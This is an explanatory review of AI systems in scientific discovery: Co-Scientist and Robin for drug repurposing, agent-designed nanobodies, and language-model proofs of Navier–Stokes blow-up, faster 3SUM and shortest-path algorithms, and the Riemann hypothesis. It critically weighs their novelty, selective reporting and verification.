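Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe a group of agents that all ran on Google's Gemini 2.0 model. A scientist types in a goal, such as finding existing drugs that might treat a certain cancer, and the system turns it into criteria for a good hypothesis. A supervisor agent then shares out the work, which goes round in a loop:

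1. Generate. One agent searches the literature and writes hypotheses. It also stages debates between imaginary experts to improve them.
2. Criticise. A second agent acts as a peer reviewer. It throws out obviously flawed ideas, checks the rest against papers it finds online, and splits each hypothesis into its assumptions to look for a weak one.
3. Rank. Hypotheses compete in pairs. A model argues over the two and picks a winner. Each hypothesis starts with a rating of 1,200, which goes up with wins and down with losses, as in the Elo system for chess players.
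4. Revise. Another agent combines, simplifies or reworks the leading hypotheses. The originals stay in the tournament, so a revision has to win its own matches.
5. Summarise. A last agent lists the faults that keep coming up and adds the list to the other agents' instructions for the next round. At the end it writes an overview for the scientist.

The scientist can add ideas or reviews at any point. According to Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), most of the computing goes into checking the hypotheses.

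Over 203 research goals, the ratings rose the longer the system worked. But a Gemini model judges the matches, so this mostly shows that Gemini rates the system's later ideas higher. Gottweis and colleagues also tested the reviewing agent on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions with known answers. It scored a correct answer above a wrong one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Web search hardly changed that figure, but it lowered the agent's novelty rating for ideas already in print from 6.14 out of 10 to 2.38.

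Experts also posed 11 biomedical problems and ranked four systems' answers to them. Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, only slightly better than the 2.5 expected if the experts had no preference.

### Leukaemia

Gottweis and colleagues had Co-Scientist search 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer, more than 78,000 possible pairs. They then asked it to find existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer, and gave its 30 top-ranked proposals to cancer specialists, who picked five. An expert wrote the goal in less than an hour, and choosing the candidates took about three hours.

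The researchers tested the drugs on four leukaemia cell lines, which are cancer cells that keep dividing in a dish. They treated the cells with a range of doses to find the IC50, the concentration that cuts growth by half. A lower IC50 means a more potent drug. They also tested the drugs on a control line called TK6, which comes from white blood cells without leukaemia, to check whether the drugs simply killed every kind of cell.

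Three of the five drugs worked: binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin. Pravastatin and dimethyl fumarate had little or no effect on the leukaemia line in which the researchers report testing them.

The best result was for binimetinib, a melanoma drug. In the leukaemia lines other than NOMO-1, its IC50 was as low as 2 nanomolar (billionths of a mole per litre), and it was much higher in the control cells. However, doctors had already given binimetinib to leukaemia patients. A phase II trial published in 2019 found that it did little on its own for people whose cancer had a mutation in the RAS genes and had resisted or returned after other treatment.

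Gottweis and colleagues reply that Co-Scientist suggested a different use, as part of the first treatment, for patients with or without the mutation. That use does differ from the one tested in the trial, but later in the paper they praise the system for finding a "specific clinical niche" for binimetinib in frail, heavily pretreated patients, who are much closer to the people in the trial. Binimetinib is very potent against these cells in a dish, but it did not help most of the patients who took it, so potency in the laboratory is weak evidence that a drug will help patients.

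The other drugs weren't new to the disease either. Doctors had tested pravastatin with chemotherapy in leukaemia patients more than ten years earlier. Cerivastatin left the market in 2001 after it caused fatal muscle damage, so it lacks the good safety record that is the main advantage of an old drug. The specialists had preferred drugs with laboratory evidence of relevance to leukaemia, which favours ideas that other people have already had.

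For a second test, the researchers asked for candidates with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia. Experts took the top three, nanvuranlat, KIRA6 and leflunomide, and only KIRA6 worked. It blocks a protein called IRE1α, which helps cells to cope with badly folded proteins. These were its IC50 values:

| Cells | IC50 of KIRA6 (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 |
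| TK6 (control) | 180 |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold difference in sensitivity to KIRA6 between KG-1a and the control cells. But two of the four leukaemia lines were harder to kill than the control cells, and a third was about the same. A dose that killed most of the HL-60 cells would also kill most of the healthy cells. Gottweis and colleagues suggest that KIRA6 may work best on primitive, stem-like leukaemia cells such as KG-1a. This is a reasonable new hypothesis, but results from one cell line can't establish it.

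The KIRA6 proposal is also only partly novel. Researchers had studied IRE1α in this leukaemia, though not with this compound, according to Co-Scientist's own review, which rated the idea as moderately novel. That seems fair, although the researchers call KIRA6 "completely novel" in the caption to their graph. The test does not confirm the explanation behind the proposal. Biologists reported in 2019 that KIRA6 also strongly blocks KIT, a protein that some leukaemias depend on, so it may not kill the cells by blocking IRE1α.

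Leflunomide failed, so the system had chosen a weak member of a promising class of drugs. The drug's active form blocks an enzyme that leukaemia cells need to make building blocks for DNA, and a group in Boston had shown in 2016 that blocking this enzyme could treat the disease in mice.

Finally, the researchers tried seven combinations of two or three drugs on two of the cell lines. In MOLM-13 cells, most of the combinations were synergistic, meaning that the drugs together did more than their separate effects would predict. In KG-1a cells, some were synergistic, but in others the drugs interfered with each other. It makes sense to use such a system to look for combinations, because there are far too many to test them all.

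### Liver scarring

The fibrosis project looked for ways to stop scar tissue from building up in the liver. Co-Scientist proposed targets among the proteins that switch genes on and off by changing how the cell packs its DNA. Experts picked the three top-ranked hypotheses, and the system named drugs that act on those targets. Researchers tested the drugs on organoids, which are tiny clumps of human liver tissue grown from cells. Drugs for two of the three hypotheses reduced scarring without harming the cells.

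The *Nature* paper covers all this in one paragraph. It gives no doses, and it cites a separate 2025 paper for the controls instead of describing them.

One of the two successful drugs was vorinostat, which is already approved for a cancer of the immune system. Gottweis and colleagues present this as an unexpected connection between cancer and liver disease. But vorinostat is an HDAC inhibitor, and biologists had linked that class of drugs to liver scarring long before. In 1999 a team reported that another HDAC inhibitor, trichostatin A, stopped rat liver cells from turning into the type that produces scar tissue. So Co-Scientist picked an approved drug from a class that already had evidence behind it. This is useful because an approved drug can reach a trial sooner, but it is a much smaller step than linking two unrelated fields.

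Co-Scientist also proposed a mechanism by which bacteria share genes. The mechanism matched unpublished findings by the researchers who had set the question, but its novelty was disputed.

### Robin and macular degeneration

Dry age-related macular degeneration gradually destroys the centre of the retina. A layer of cells behind the retina normally engulfs and digests worn-out pieces of the light-sensing cells. This process, called phagocytosis, works less well in people with the disease.

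In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe a system of the same name that starts from only the name of a disease. It combines three agents, two for searching the literature and one, called Finch, for analysing data. OpenAI's o4-mini writes the hypotheses, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks them in a tournament. Robin processed 151 papers, suggested ten possible causes of the disease and narrowed the search to drugs that increase phagocytosis. After processing about 400 more papers, it proposed 30 candidate drugs. The researchers tested the highest-ranked ones and gave the data back to Robin, which proposed a second set.

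The researchers built the judge by having experts compare pairs of Robin's proposals, then having another model write instructions for the judge to imitate the experts' choices. On average, about seven of the judge's top ten proposals were also in the experts' top ten. The judge therefore favours proposals that experts find promising, and these may not work.

The researchers used ARPE-19, a standard line of human retinal cells. They added a drug, waited an hour, and then added particles that glow once a cell has swallowed them. Three hours later they measured the glow. Control cells received only DMSO, the solvent that carries the drugs. Robin had suggested using pieces of light-sensing cells as the particles, but the researchers used particles made from bacteria because they were easier to get. The test therefore measured how well the cells swallow bacterial particles, and a drug might affect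 this differently from how well the cells clear the waste that builds up in an eye.

The first round identified Y-27632, a laboratory compound that blocks enzymes called ROCK. Robin then suggested measuring which genes the compound affects, and Finch found that it tripled the activity of a gene that helps cells get rid of fats. In the second round, the best candidate was ripasudil, a ROCK inhibitor that doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma. Finch calculated that it increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold, while a human analysing the same data calculated a 1.75-fold increase.

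Ghareeb and colleagues report both figures but don't explain the gap, which is large enough to affect how seriously to take the drug. Finch's answers vary from run to run, so Robin can launch ten analyses and check whether they agree. That helps with random variation, but all ten runs could make the same mistake.

The comparison between the two drugs is also weak. Ghareeb and colleagues used ripasudil at 100 micromolar and Y-27632 at 20 micromolar, the highest dose they found in the literature for each. Ripasudil may have performed better because its concentration was five times higher. The researchers acknowledge that a proper comparison would need more doses and longer exposure.

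The *Nature* version, *A multi-agent system for automating scientific discovery* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2026), is stronger. It adds a second successful drug, KL001, which acts on the cells' internal clock. FutureHouse reports in an update to *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) that tests on cells taken directly from human retinal tissue also supported Robin's findings. Such cells behave more like those in an eye than cells from a long-established line do.

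### Was ripasudil a new idea?

Ghareeb and colleagues say that nobody had proposed ripasudil for the dry form of the disease. They acknowledge that other scientists had suggested ROCK inhibitors for the wet form, in which new blood vessels leak into the retina. They traced Robin's first idea to one of the papers it had searched, which showed that Y-27632 helps sluggish retinal cells from human donors engulf more material.

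Other parts of the idea had also been published. Schreiter, Vafia and colleagues had already screened for compounds that make these cells engulf more of the waste (*A Human Retinal Pigment Epithelium-Based Screening Platform*, 2020). A 2021 paper that the preprint cites had found that blocking ROCK restores phagocytosis in retinal cells that lack an important receptor. One of its two authors, Silvia Finnemann, later co-authored the *Nature* paper.

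After reading the preprint, Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, searched online for earlier versions. He told Tran, in *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, that he thought FutureHouse would readily admit that anyone in the field would have known this was a meaningful hypothesis. FutureHouse replied that, as far as it knew, no other group had proposed ROCK inhibitors for the dry form, and that it would have been very hard to arrive at the idea without its agents. It also said the idea was not a "move 37", a leap like AlphaGo's famous move. Andrew White, a co-founder, argued that people can debate how obvious the idea was, but that it will help patients in the end. No clinical trial has yet tested whether it does.

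Both sides are probably right about the facts. Ripasudil for dry macular degeneration is an A-B-C inference like Swanson's: ROCK inhibitors increase phagocytosis, and weak phagocytosis is associated with the disease. The step was small, because specialists knew both links and had already considered the same class of drug for the wet form, but the idea seems to be new to the literature. KL001 may be the more original suggestion, since FutureHouse knows of no earlier proposal to treat the disease through the cells' internal clock.

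None of the experiments could have settled this argument about novelty, because they tested whether the hypotheses were true. Ripasudil would have had the same effect on the cells if ten groups had already proposed it. Only a search of earlier work can provide evidence that a hypothesis is new. Press coverage often confuses the two questions because "validated in the laboratory" sounds like an answer to both.

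### What the design software contributed

Drug repurposing suits a language model because most of the work is connecting statements in papers. Designing a new protein requires calculations of shape and energy that a text model does badly, so researchers have models operate specialised software.

The Virtual Lab, which Kyle Swanson and colleagues at Stanford University published in *Nature* in 2025, is the clearest case. A language model acting as principal investigator held meetings with other agents acting as an immunologist, a computational biologist and a machine-learning specialist, while a person set the agenda. Their task was to design nanobodies (small proteins derived from the antibodies of llamas and their relatives) that would bind to recent variants of the COVID-19 virus.

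The agents modified four existing nanobodies instead of designing new ones. They chose three tools and wrote the code to connect them. ESM, a model trained on protein sequences, suggested mutations that looked natural. AlphaFold-Multimer predicted how each mutated nanobody would fit against the virus, and Rosetta estimated how strongly it would bind. The researchers made and tested 92 of the designs in the laboratory. Two bound better to a recent variant, JN.1 or KP.3, while still binding strongly to the original virus.

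The language model planned the work, chose the tools and wrote the code, but nearly all the information about which mutations to make came from the specialised tools, and the starting nanobodies came from earlier human work. A competent specialist might have set up much the same procedure, so the experiment is better evidence that agents can do a specialist's planning than that they know things about proteins that the specialist doesn't.

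The same problem arises with Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5 matched skilled people at protein design. In August 2026, outside laboratories tested Claude's designs for protein binders, which are proteins meant to stick to a chosen target. This is an improvement because the developer no longer evaluates its own designs, but a binding test still measures the model and the software together. Separating their contributions would require giving the same software and the same number of attempts to an expert and to a simple script with default settings, then counting the binders from each.

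### Connecting Co-Scientist to instruments

In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (August 2026), Schmidgall, Zhu and colleagues at Google connected Co-Scientist to a partly automated reactor that builds up thin layers of material from hot gases. They wanted a safer way to make MXenes, a family of extremely thin metal compounds that chemists usually produce by etching with dangerous chemicals. The reactor produced a layered material with important structural similarities to the target.

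According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, this took 25 rounds of human feedback, and the team has not yet confirmed how the atoms are arranged. In a separate experiment, the system made three kinds of semiconductor film at the first attempt. People led the materials work and shared the biology work with the system, which ran on its own only in computer science. Agents that write papers have also got furthest without human help in fields where every test is a program.

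*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that much of an automated laboratory's independence comes from reliable scheduling software, calibrated instruments, samples that machines can identify and algorithms that choose the next experiment. It adds that models that were good at answering questions about a field were not reliably competent in the laboratory. One of its examples is Coscientist, which used GPT-4 to run chemistry experiments and is unrelated to Google's system of a similar name.

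### How many proposals failed?

Whether any of these results is impressive depends on how many proposals people tested and how many they left alone:

| Project | Proposals | Tested | Successes reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist, leukaemia, first set | 30 | 5 | 3 |
| Co-Scientist, leukaemia, no earlier evidence | Not stated | 3 | 1 |
| Co-Scientist, liver scarring | Not stated | 3 | 2 |
| Robin, first round | 30 | 5 or 10 | Y-27632 |
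| Robin, second round | Not stated | 10 | Ripasudil, later also KL001 |
| Virtual Lab | 92 | 92 | 2 with better binding to a recent variant |

Even these figures are uncertain. For Robin's first round, the preprint describes five tests, while FutureHouse's announcement says ten. The preprint's list of drugs and doses supports the higher number. It contains 21 compounds, two of which the researchers gave together, which makes 20 treatments, or ten in each round. If so, the main text of the preprint leaves out five candidates, presumably because nothing interesting happened. Even if nobody meant to hide them, the omission would make the system look better, because readers would count one success in five instead of one in ten.

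The Co-Scientist paper reports most of the system's failures in the text, but the caption of its first figure states that experiments verified all of the system's hypotheses. According to the paper, four of the eight single drugs for leukaemia and one of the three for liver scarring did not work, and 25 of the first 30 leukaemia proposals were never tested in the laboratory. The data from these experiments are not public.

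Testing only the proposals that experts like raises the success rate, so we can infer little about the other 25 proposals from three successes out of five. The specialists also share the credit because they chose which proposals to test. The paper doesn't report how the leukaemia drugs compared with drugs that specialists had chosen without the system, or with drugs chosen at random.

A comparison like this is necessary because many drugs slow cancer cells in a dish. Nobody knows what share of the drugs a specialist might plausibly consider would have passed the leukaemia test. If it were 10%, picking eight at random would give four or more successes only about once in 200 tries, and Co-Scientist's record would be strong evidence of skill. If it were 40%, random picking would do as well about 41% of the time, and the record would be almost no evidence of skill.

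The drug that comes top of twenty has usually benefited more than the others from chance variation in the measurements, so its effect tends to shrink when somebody repeats the experiment. This is another reason to treat ripasudil's 7.5-fold figure with caution and to value the later tests on fresh human cells.

Gottweis and colleagues point out that Co-Scientist has little access to negative results, so it may propose a drug that several laboratories have already tried without success. According to Clinical Laboratory International, a trade magazine, both *Nature* papers describe a need for better access to negative and unpublished results.

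Zitnik and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, explain why biology can't simply copy the cheap trial and error that works in mathematics. Each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer, so feedback for a model to learn from is rare, late and noisy. Robin got two rounds of feedback on drug candidates in a project that took two and a half months from first idea to submitted paper.

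Zitnik and colleagues think the full cycle, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, is still often anecdotal. They describe a workflow in which scientists choose the experiments and an AI system keeps a record linking every result to the hypothesis behind it. A record that also listed the proposals people rejected would answer most of the questions that the Robin and Co-Scientist papers leave open, and would give later systems some failures to learn from.

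## New proofs and algorithms found with language models

Mathematics gives the clearest evidence on whether a language model can make a discovery. A computer can check a very long proof in hours, while a biologist may need months to test a model's idea for a drug. Mathematicians also keep track of which famous problems are still open, and so many people have tried them that a solution is almost certainly new. It is harder to tell whether a solution to a less famous problem is new. In October 2025, supposedly new solutions to several Erdős problems thought to be open turned out to be in old papers.

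### What a proof checker guarantees

Mathematicians who want a computer to check a proof usually write it in Lean, a programming language in which definitions, theorems and proofs are all code. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier steps by the rules of logic. This rules out the gaps that ordinary written proofs leave for an expert to fill, where a mistake in a fluent argument can go unnoticed.

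A few things can still go wrong. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026), the Xena Project, which promotes Lean among mathematicians, lists four conditions for trusting such a proof:

1. The statement in Lean means what mathematicians take it to mean. For the counting numbers, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0, so a careless statement that uses subtraction can be much easier to prove than the intended one.
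2. The code runs without errors on other people's computers.
3. The code proves that exact statement and not a similar one.
4. The proof is valid, and no trick in the code has fooled the checker.

The first condition still needs a person who understands the mathematics, but reading one statement takes far less time than reading the proof.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

The first well-known discoveries with language models came from a simpler kind of check, a program that gives each answer a score. Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind described their system, FunSearch, in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023). A person writes a program that solves the problem badly, marks the part that the model may change, and supplies the scoring code. The system then repeats four steps:

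1. It picks a few of the best versions so far and puts them in the model's prompt.
2. The model writes a new version.
3. The system runs the new version and discards it if it crashes or breaks the rules.
4. It stores any version that works, along with its score.

A typical search repeated this loop about a million times. Most of the model's versions were useless, but the scoring code removed them using very little computation.

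The best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of strings of the same length, made from the digits 0, 1 and 2, in which no three strings form a line. Three strings form a line if, in every position, their digits are either all the same or all different, as with 00, 01 and 02. The problem is to find the largest cap set for a given length.

FunSearch used a fixed procedure that went through the strings in some order and kept each one unless it completed a line with strings already kept. For strings of length two in numerical order, it keeps 00, 01, 10 and 11 and rejects the rest, which gives a cap set of four. For length eight, numerical order gives a cap set of 256. FunSearch had the model try to write a better rule for ordering the strings. The largest cap set that mathematicians had found for length eight had 496 strings, and one of the model's rules produced one with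 512.

The result was not in the literature, and anyone can check it by looking for lines among the 512 strings. People posed the problem and wrote the procedure, and the model contributed the ordering rule. The result does not show that 512 is the maximum, because this kind of search can find examples but can't prove that no larger one exists.

AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in 2025, used stronger models and let them edit whole programs. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, compared with 64 for the school method and 49 for Volker Strassen's method from 1969. On more than 50 open problems, it matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%.

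Yu and colleagues would probably call much of this exploration, because they reserve "discovery" for a search that reaches ideas outside the space it started with. The cap set result barely qualifies under that definition, since people had set the procedure in advance, but the definition would also exclude most of what mathematicians publish.

### Navier–Stokes with an outside force

By 2026, language models were writing whole proofs. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. Since the 1930s, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a prize of a million dollars.

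The institute accepts a proof of any of four statements. In statements A and B, a flow with no outside force always stays smooth. In C and D, which allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid, a flow can break down. Scientific American describes the force as an often ignored part of the problem.

Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years on the problem. Tao (2026) explains their strategy in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*. They start with a flow and the force that produces it. They add a rapidly oscillating correction that makes the flow more violent near the blow-up time, chosen so that the force hardly has to change, and then add finer and finer corrections in the same way. If the corrections added speeds of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and forces of 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, the speed would grow without limit while the total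 force never went above 2. The actual requirement is harder to meet, because the force also has to stay smooth.

The mathematicians Buckmaster and Alpöge used several language models to extend this strategy to the Euler equations with a smooth force. The Euler equations are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity, the internal friction that tends to smooth out a flow. The pair checked their proof in Lean and released it in September 2026.

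Hours later, on 8 September, OpenAI announced a proof of the Navier–Stokes version, which its agents had found on 5 September. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the method. On 1 September, after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems, staff set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. Groups of agents could message each other, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Different groups received different versions of the problem, from A to D.

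The staff also gave the agents some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours and proved that the Euler equations can blow up with no outside force. The staff then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising problem, moved agents to it from the other problems and gave them the Euler proof. The staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to share each group's best ideas with the others.

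A group of about 10,000 agents produced a proof in 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean and check it. In the proof, a fluid at rest starts to move under a smooth force and forms a vortex that spirals inwards, becoming longer and thinner as it speeds up. Several terms in the equations become enormous but nearly cancel, leaving the smooth force.

The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on the Navier–Stokes problem and 300 billion on all the problems together. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The blogger Simon Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost about $6.5 million, several times the prize, which OpenAI says it doesn't intend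 to claim.

### The dispute over credit

According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI focused on forcing only after hearing about his work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies this, saying that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the work before it was public and that the two sets of proofs differ significantly. It acknowledges that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first to solve the forced Euler problem.

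Buckmaster had been using OpenAI's tools for the project. In its announcement, the company said that data from this use was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but did not rule it out. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reports the firmer position that Buckmaster's prompts to the coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced the model.

The public evidence doesn't show what OpenAI's staff knew. The agents could have arrived at forcing without a tip, because the force appears in statements C and D and the agents could have read Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published papers. But OpenAI itself says that a rumour about the pair's work prompted the effort. OpenAI offered to show the pair all its prompts. Publishing them, as Marelli and colleagues recommend for any research that uses models, would let other mathematicians judge how much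 guidance the agents had.

The answer matters a lot for credit but less for whether the proof was a discovery. A tip to try forcing would have given the agents a direction, but they would still have had to work out how to build the vortex and keep the force smooth. Either way, the approach came from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and the agents produced the proof for Navier–Stokes.

### Navier–Stokes without a force

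On 20 November 2026 Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force. Tao (2026) writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the two used AI heavily and followed one of the routes that experts had expected to work. They used a computer to build an approximate flow that repeats its pattern at smaller and smaller scales as the blow-up approaches, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. People had chosen the problem and largely foreseen the strategy, and the models helped to carry out a proof that nobody had managed before.

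The proof has a Lean version, but Tao thinks the written paper still needs work to reach a professional standard. The pair and Matei Coiculescu also released a readable proof of blow-up for the Euler equations without a force, the problem that OpenAI's agents had solved in September.

Readable proofs matter because mathematicians want to understand a result as well as know the answer. Tao regards solving famous problems as a stand-in for that understanding. A few days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil Navier–Stokes as a source of further advances. Engineers and weather forecasters already know how well their simulations work, so the answer has little practical use, and most of the problem's value lay in the ideas people would develop while trying to solve it. Buckmaster and Alpöge called an early version of their own proofs for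 the forced case "the worst writeup we had ever seen" and spent weeks rewriting it.

### Two assumptions about computing time

Models have also found new algorithms that people then had to prove correct. In the 3SUM problem, a program has to find out whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The standard method takes about n² steps for n numbers, or a trillion for a million numbers. In the all-pairs shortest paths problem, the program has to find the shortest route between every pair of points on a map, which takes about n³ steps for n points.

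For decades nobody had reduced either exponent, and many computer scientists assumed that nobody could. They used the two assumptions to argue that many other problems, in geometry and on networks, can't be solved much faster either.

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted both assumptions, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof. Alman and Vassilevska Williams, who are specialists in this area, simplified it and strengthened the result. They also checked the proof in the process, since they had to understand each step to rewrite it.

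The new algorithms save too few steps to speed up software in practice. For a million numbers, an exponent of 1.9992 saves about 1% of the steps, and halving them would take a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The result matters because the assumptions ruled out any improvement of this kind, however small. Arguments that relied on those assumptions now need a new basis.

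### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function turns one complex number into another. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the other zeros have real part ½. The positions of the zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and Riemann's conjecture implies that a standard formula for counting them is off by at most about 1.1 million.

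Language models made progress on the Riemann hypothesis in three steps during 2026. In August a member of staff at Anthropic asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt it. Claude failed, but it improved an old result on what fraction of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros must have real part ½, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis was no closer to a proof. In October Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that AI had proved a weaker version, which keeps the zeros a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they can lie. On 20 November Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis, found with Claude.

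Alpöge had hoped to work on this problem since student days. Alpöge says that the work with Claude began with combining two ideas that worked in a simpler setting, and that Alpöge then steered it towards the matching situation for the real problem. From there Claude went well beyond what Alpöge knew, proposing constructions in areas of mathematics that Alpöge had not mastered. The work took about six weeks. The argument is based on one that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov used for a related question. Tao's first impression was that the proof draws on the Langlands programme, a large body of modern work that connects number theory with other parts of mathematics.

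It is hard to tell how much Alpöge's guidance mattered. Claude's attempt in August failed, but both the model and the guidance may have changed by November. Nobody has reported giving the November model the problem without guidance.

Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code, about 17 million lines in 175,187 files, because no human-readable version existed. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct and met all four of the Xena Project's conditions. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained the statement of the hypothesis, which experts had examined before anyone had a proof. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that statement exactly.

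Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of them have themselves been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. The checkers read a plain exported copy so that hidden code in the original files could not interfere. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one checker finished in 3 minutes 15 seconds on a large computer and another took about 28 minutes.

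People were much slower to understand the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a draft guide that had reached 265 pages two days after the release. It derives the hypothesis from thirteen smaller statements but proves none of them outright. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. It passed Rubinstein's checks the next day.

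For a few days, the Riemann hypothesis came close to being a theorem with a computer-checked proof that nobody could follow. The result was still new, true and supported. Botvinick and Gershman's concern that people might get correct answers from AI without understanding them was realistic, though the shorter version of the proof should be easier to study.

The choice of problem also makes this result stronger evidence than the earlier ones. People had named the Riemann hypothesis as a test for AI many years before, and a week before the proof, forecasters still expected it in 2035. This helps answer a suspicion that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, considers reasonable, that AI has solved only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

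### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Most reports of mathematical success leave out the failures. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. That means it solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

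That rate is very high for open research problems, even though it would be low for a student. But "progress" can mean much less than a solution, and the rate depends on how hard the chosen problems were.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three papers because of a sign error. Three withdrawals out of 722 don't show that the error rate is low, because experts could not have read all the papers in a day. The Xena Project found that about 45% of the papers came with computer-checkable proof code. People have to check the other roughly 400 by reading them, and a tired reader can easily miss a sign error.

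Gusev and Bernal Neira faced this situation with their own agents' results. When models write proofs faster than specialists can read them, only formal checking can keep up, and the model also has to supply the formal version.

### Record elliptic curves

Easy checking does not always lead to new ideas. An elliptic curve is given by an equation such as y² = x³ − 2, and mathematicians look for its rational solutions, in which x and y are whole numbers or fractions. One is x = 3, y = 5, since 25 = 27 − 2. The tangent to the curve at that point meets the curve again at x = 1.29, y = 0.383, which is another rational solution, and repeating such steps gives infinitely many. The rank is the number of independent solutions needed to generate all the others in this way, apart from a finite number. This curve has rank 1.

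Nobody knows whether ranks can be arbitrarily large, so people compete to find curves with a high rank. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32. The searches used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, which starts from a family of curves that already have a high rank and looks for members with extra solutions.

Quanta's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026) treats these records as a sign of what AI still can't do. A computer can easily check a record by confirming that the solutions fit the equation and are independent of each other, so the searches have produced results that are true and new. But they used a method that a person devised twenty years ago, and they have not answered the underlying question of whether ranks have a limit. A higher record can't settle that question,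 so a system that only tries to beat the record gets no feedback on whether it is approaching an answer.

This is an example of something a score does not measure. It should not count as proof of a lasting limit, because the Riemann hypothesis also looked out of reach in August.

### Who posed the problems and how people checked the answers

| Result | Who posed the problem | Where the approach came from | How people checked the result |
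|---|---|---|---|
| Cap set of 512 | Mathematicians | People wrote the procedure, and the model wrote the ordering rule | A program looked for lines |
| Navier–Stokes with a force | Clay Mathematics Institute | Forcing from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and the rest from agents | Lean |
| Navier–Stokes without a force | Mathematicians | A route that experts expected to work | Lean |
| 3SUM and shortest paths | Computer scientists | Anthropic's model | Two specialists rewrote the proof |
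| Riemann hypothesis | Riemann | Alpöge and Claude | Lean and several independent checkers |
| Curves of rank at least 32 | Mathematicians | Elkies | Direct calculation |

These results refute the claim that language models cannot produce new knowledge. Nobody had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before November 2026, so no training document contained one, and the model's proof passed a checker that ignores style and plausibility. The model relied on a great deal of published mathematics, as any human author would have. Theories that predict almost all of a model's statements will be false if they weren't in its training data, such as the one based on monofacts, may describe what a model writes unprompted, but not a model whose output goes through a checker.

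These discoveries came from systems that include people, search software and proof checkers, as the table's third column details. There is some truth in the objection that a language model made none of them on its own. But a checker can't write a proof, and the model did most of the work of writing the proofs for Navier–Stokes with a force and for the two computing assumptions.

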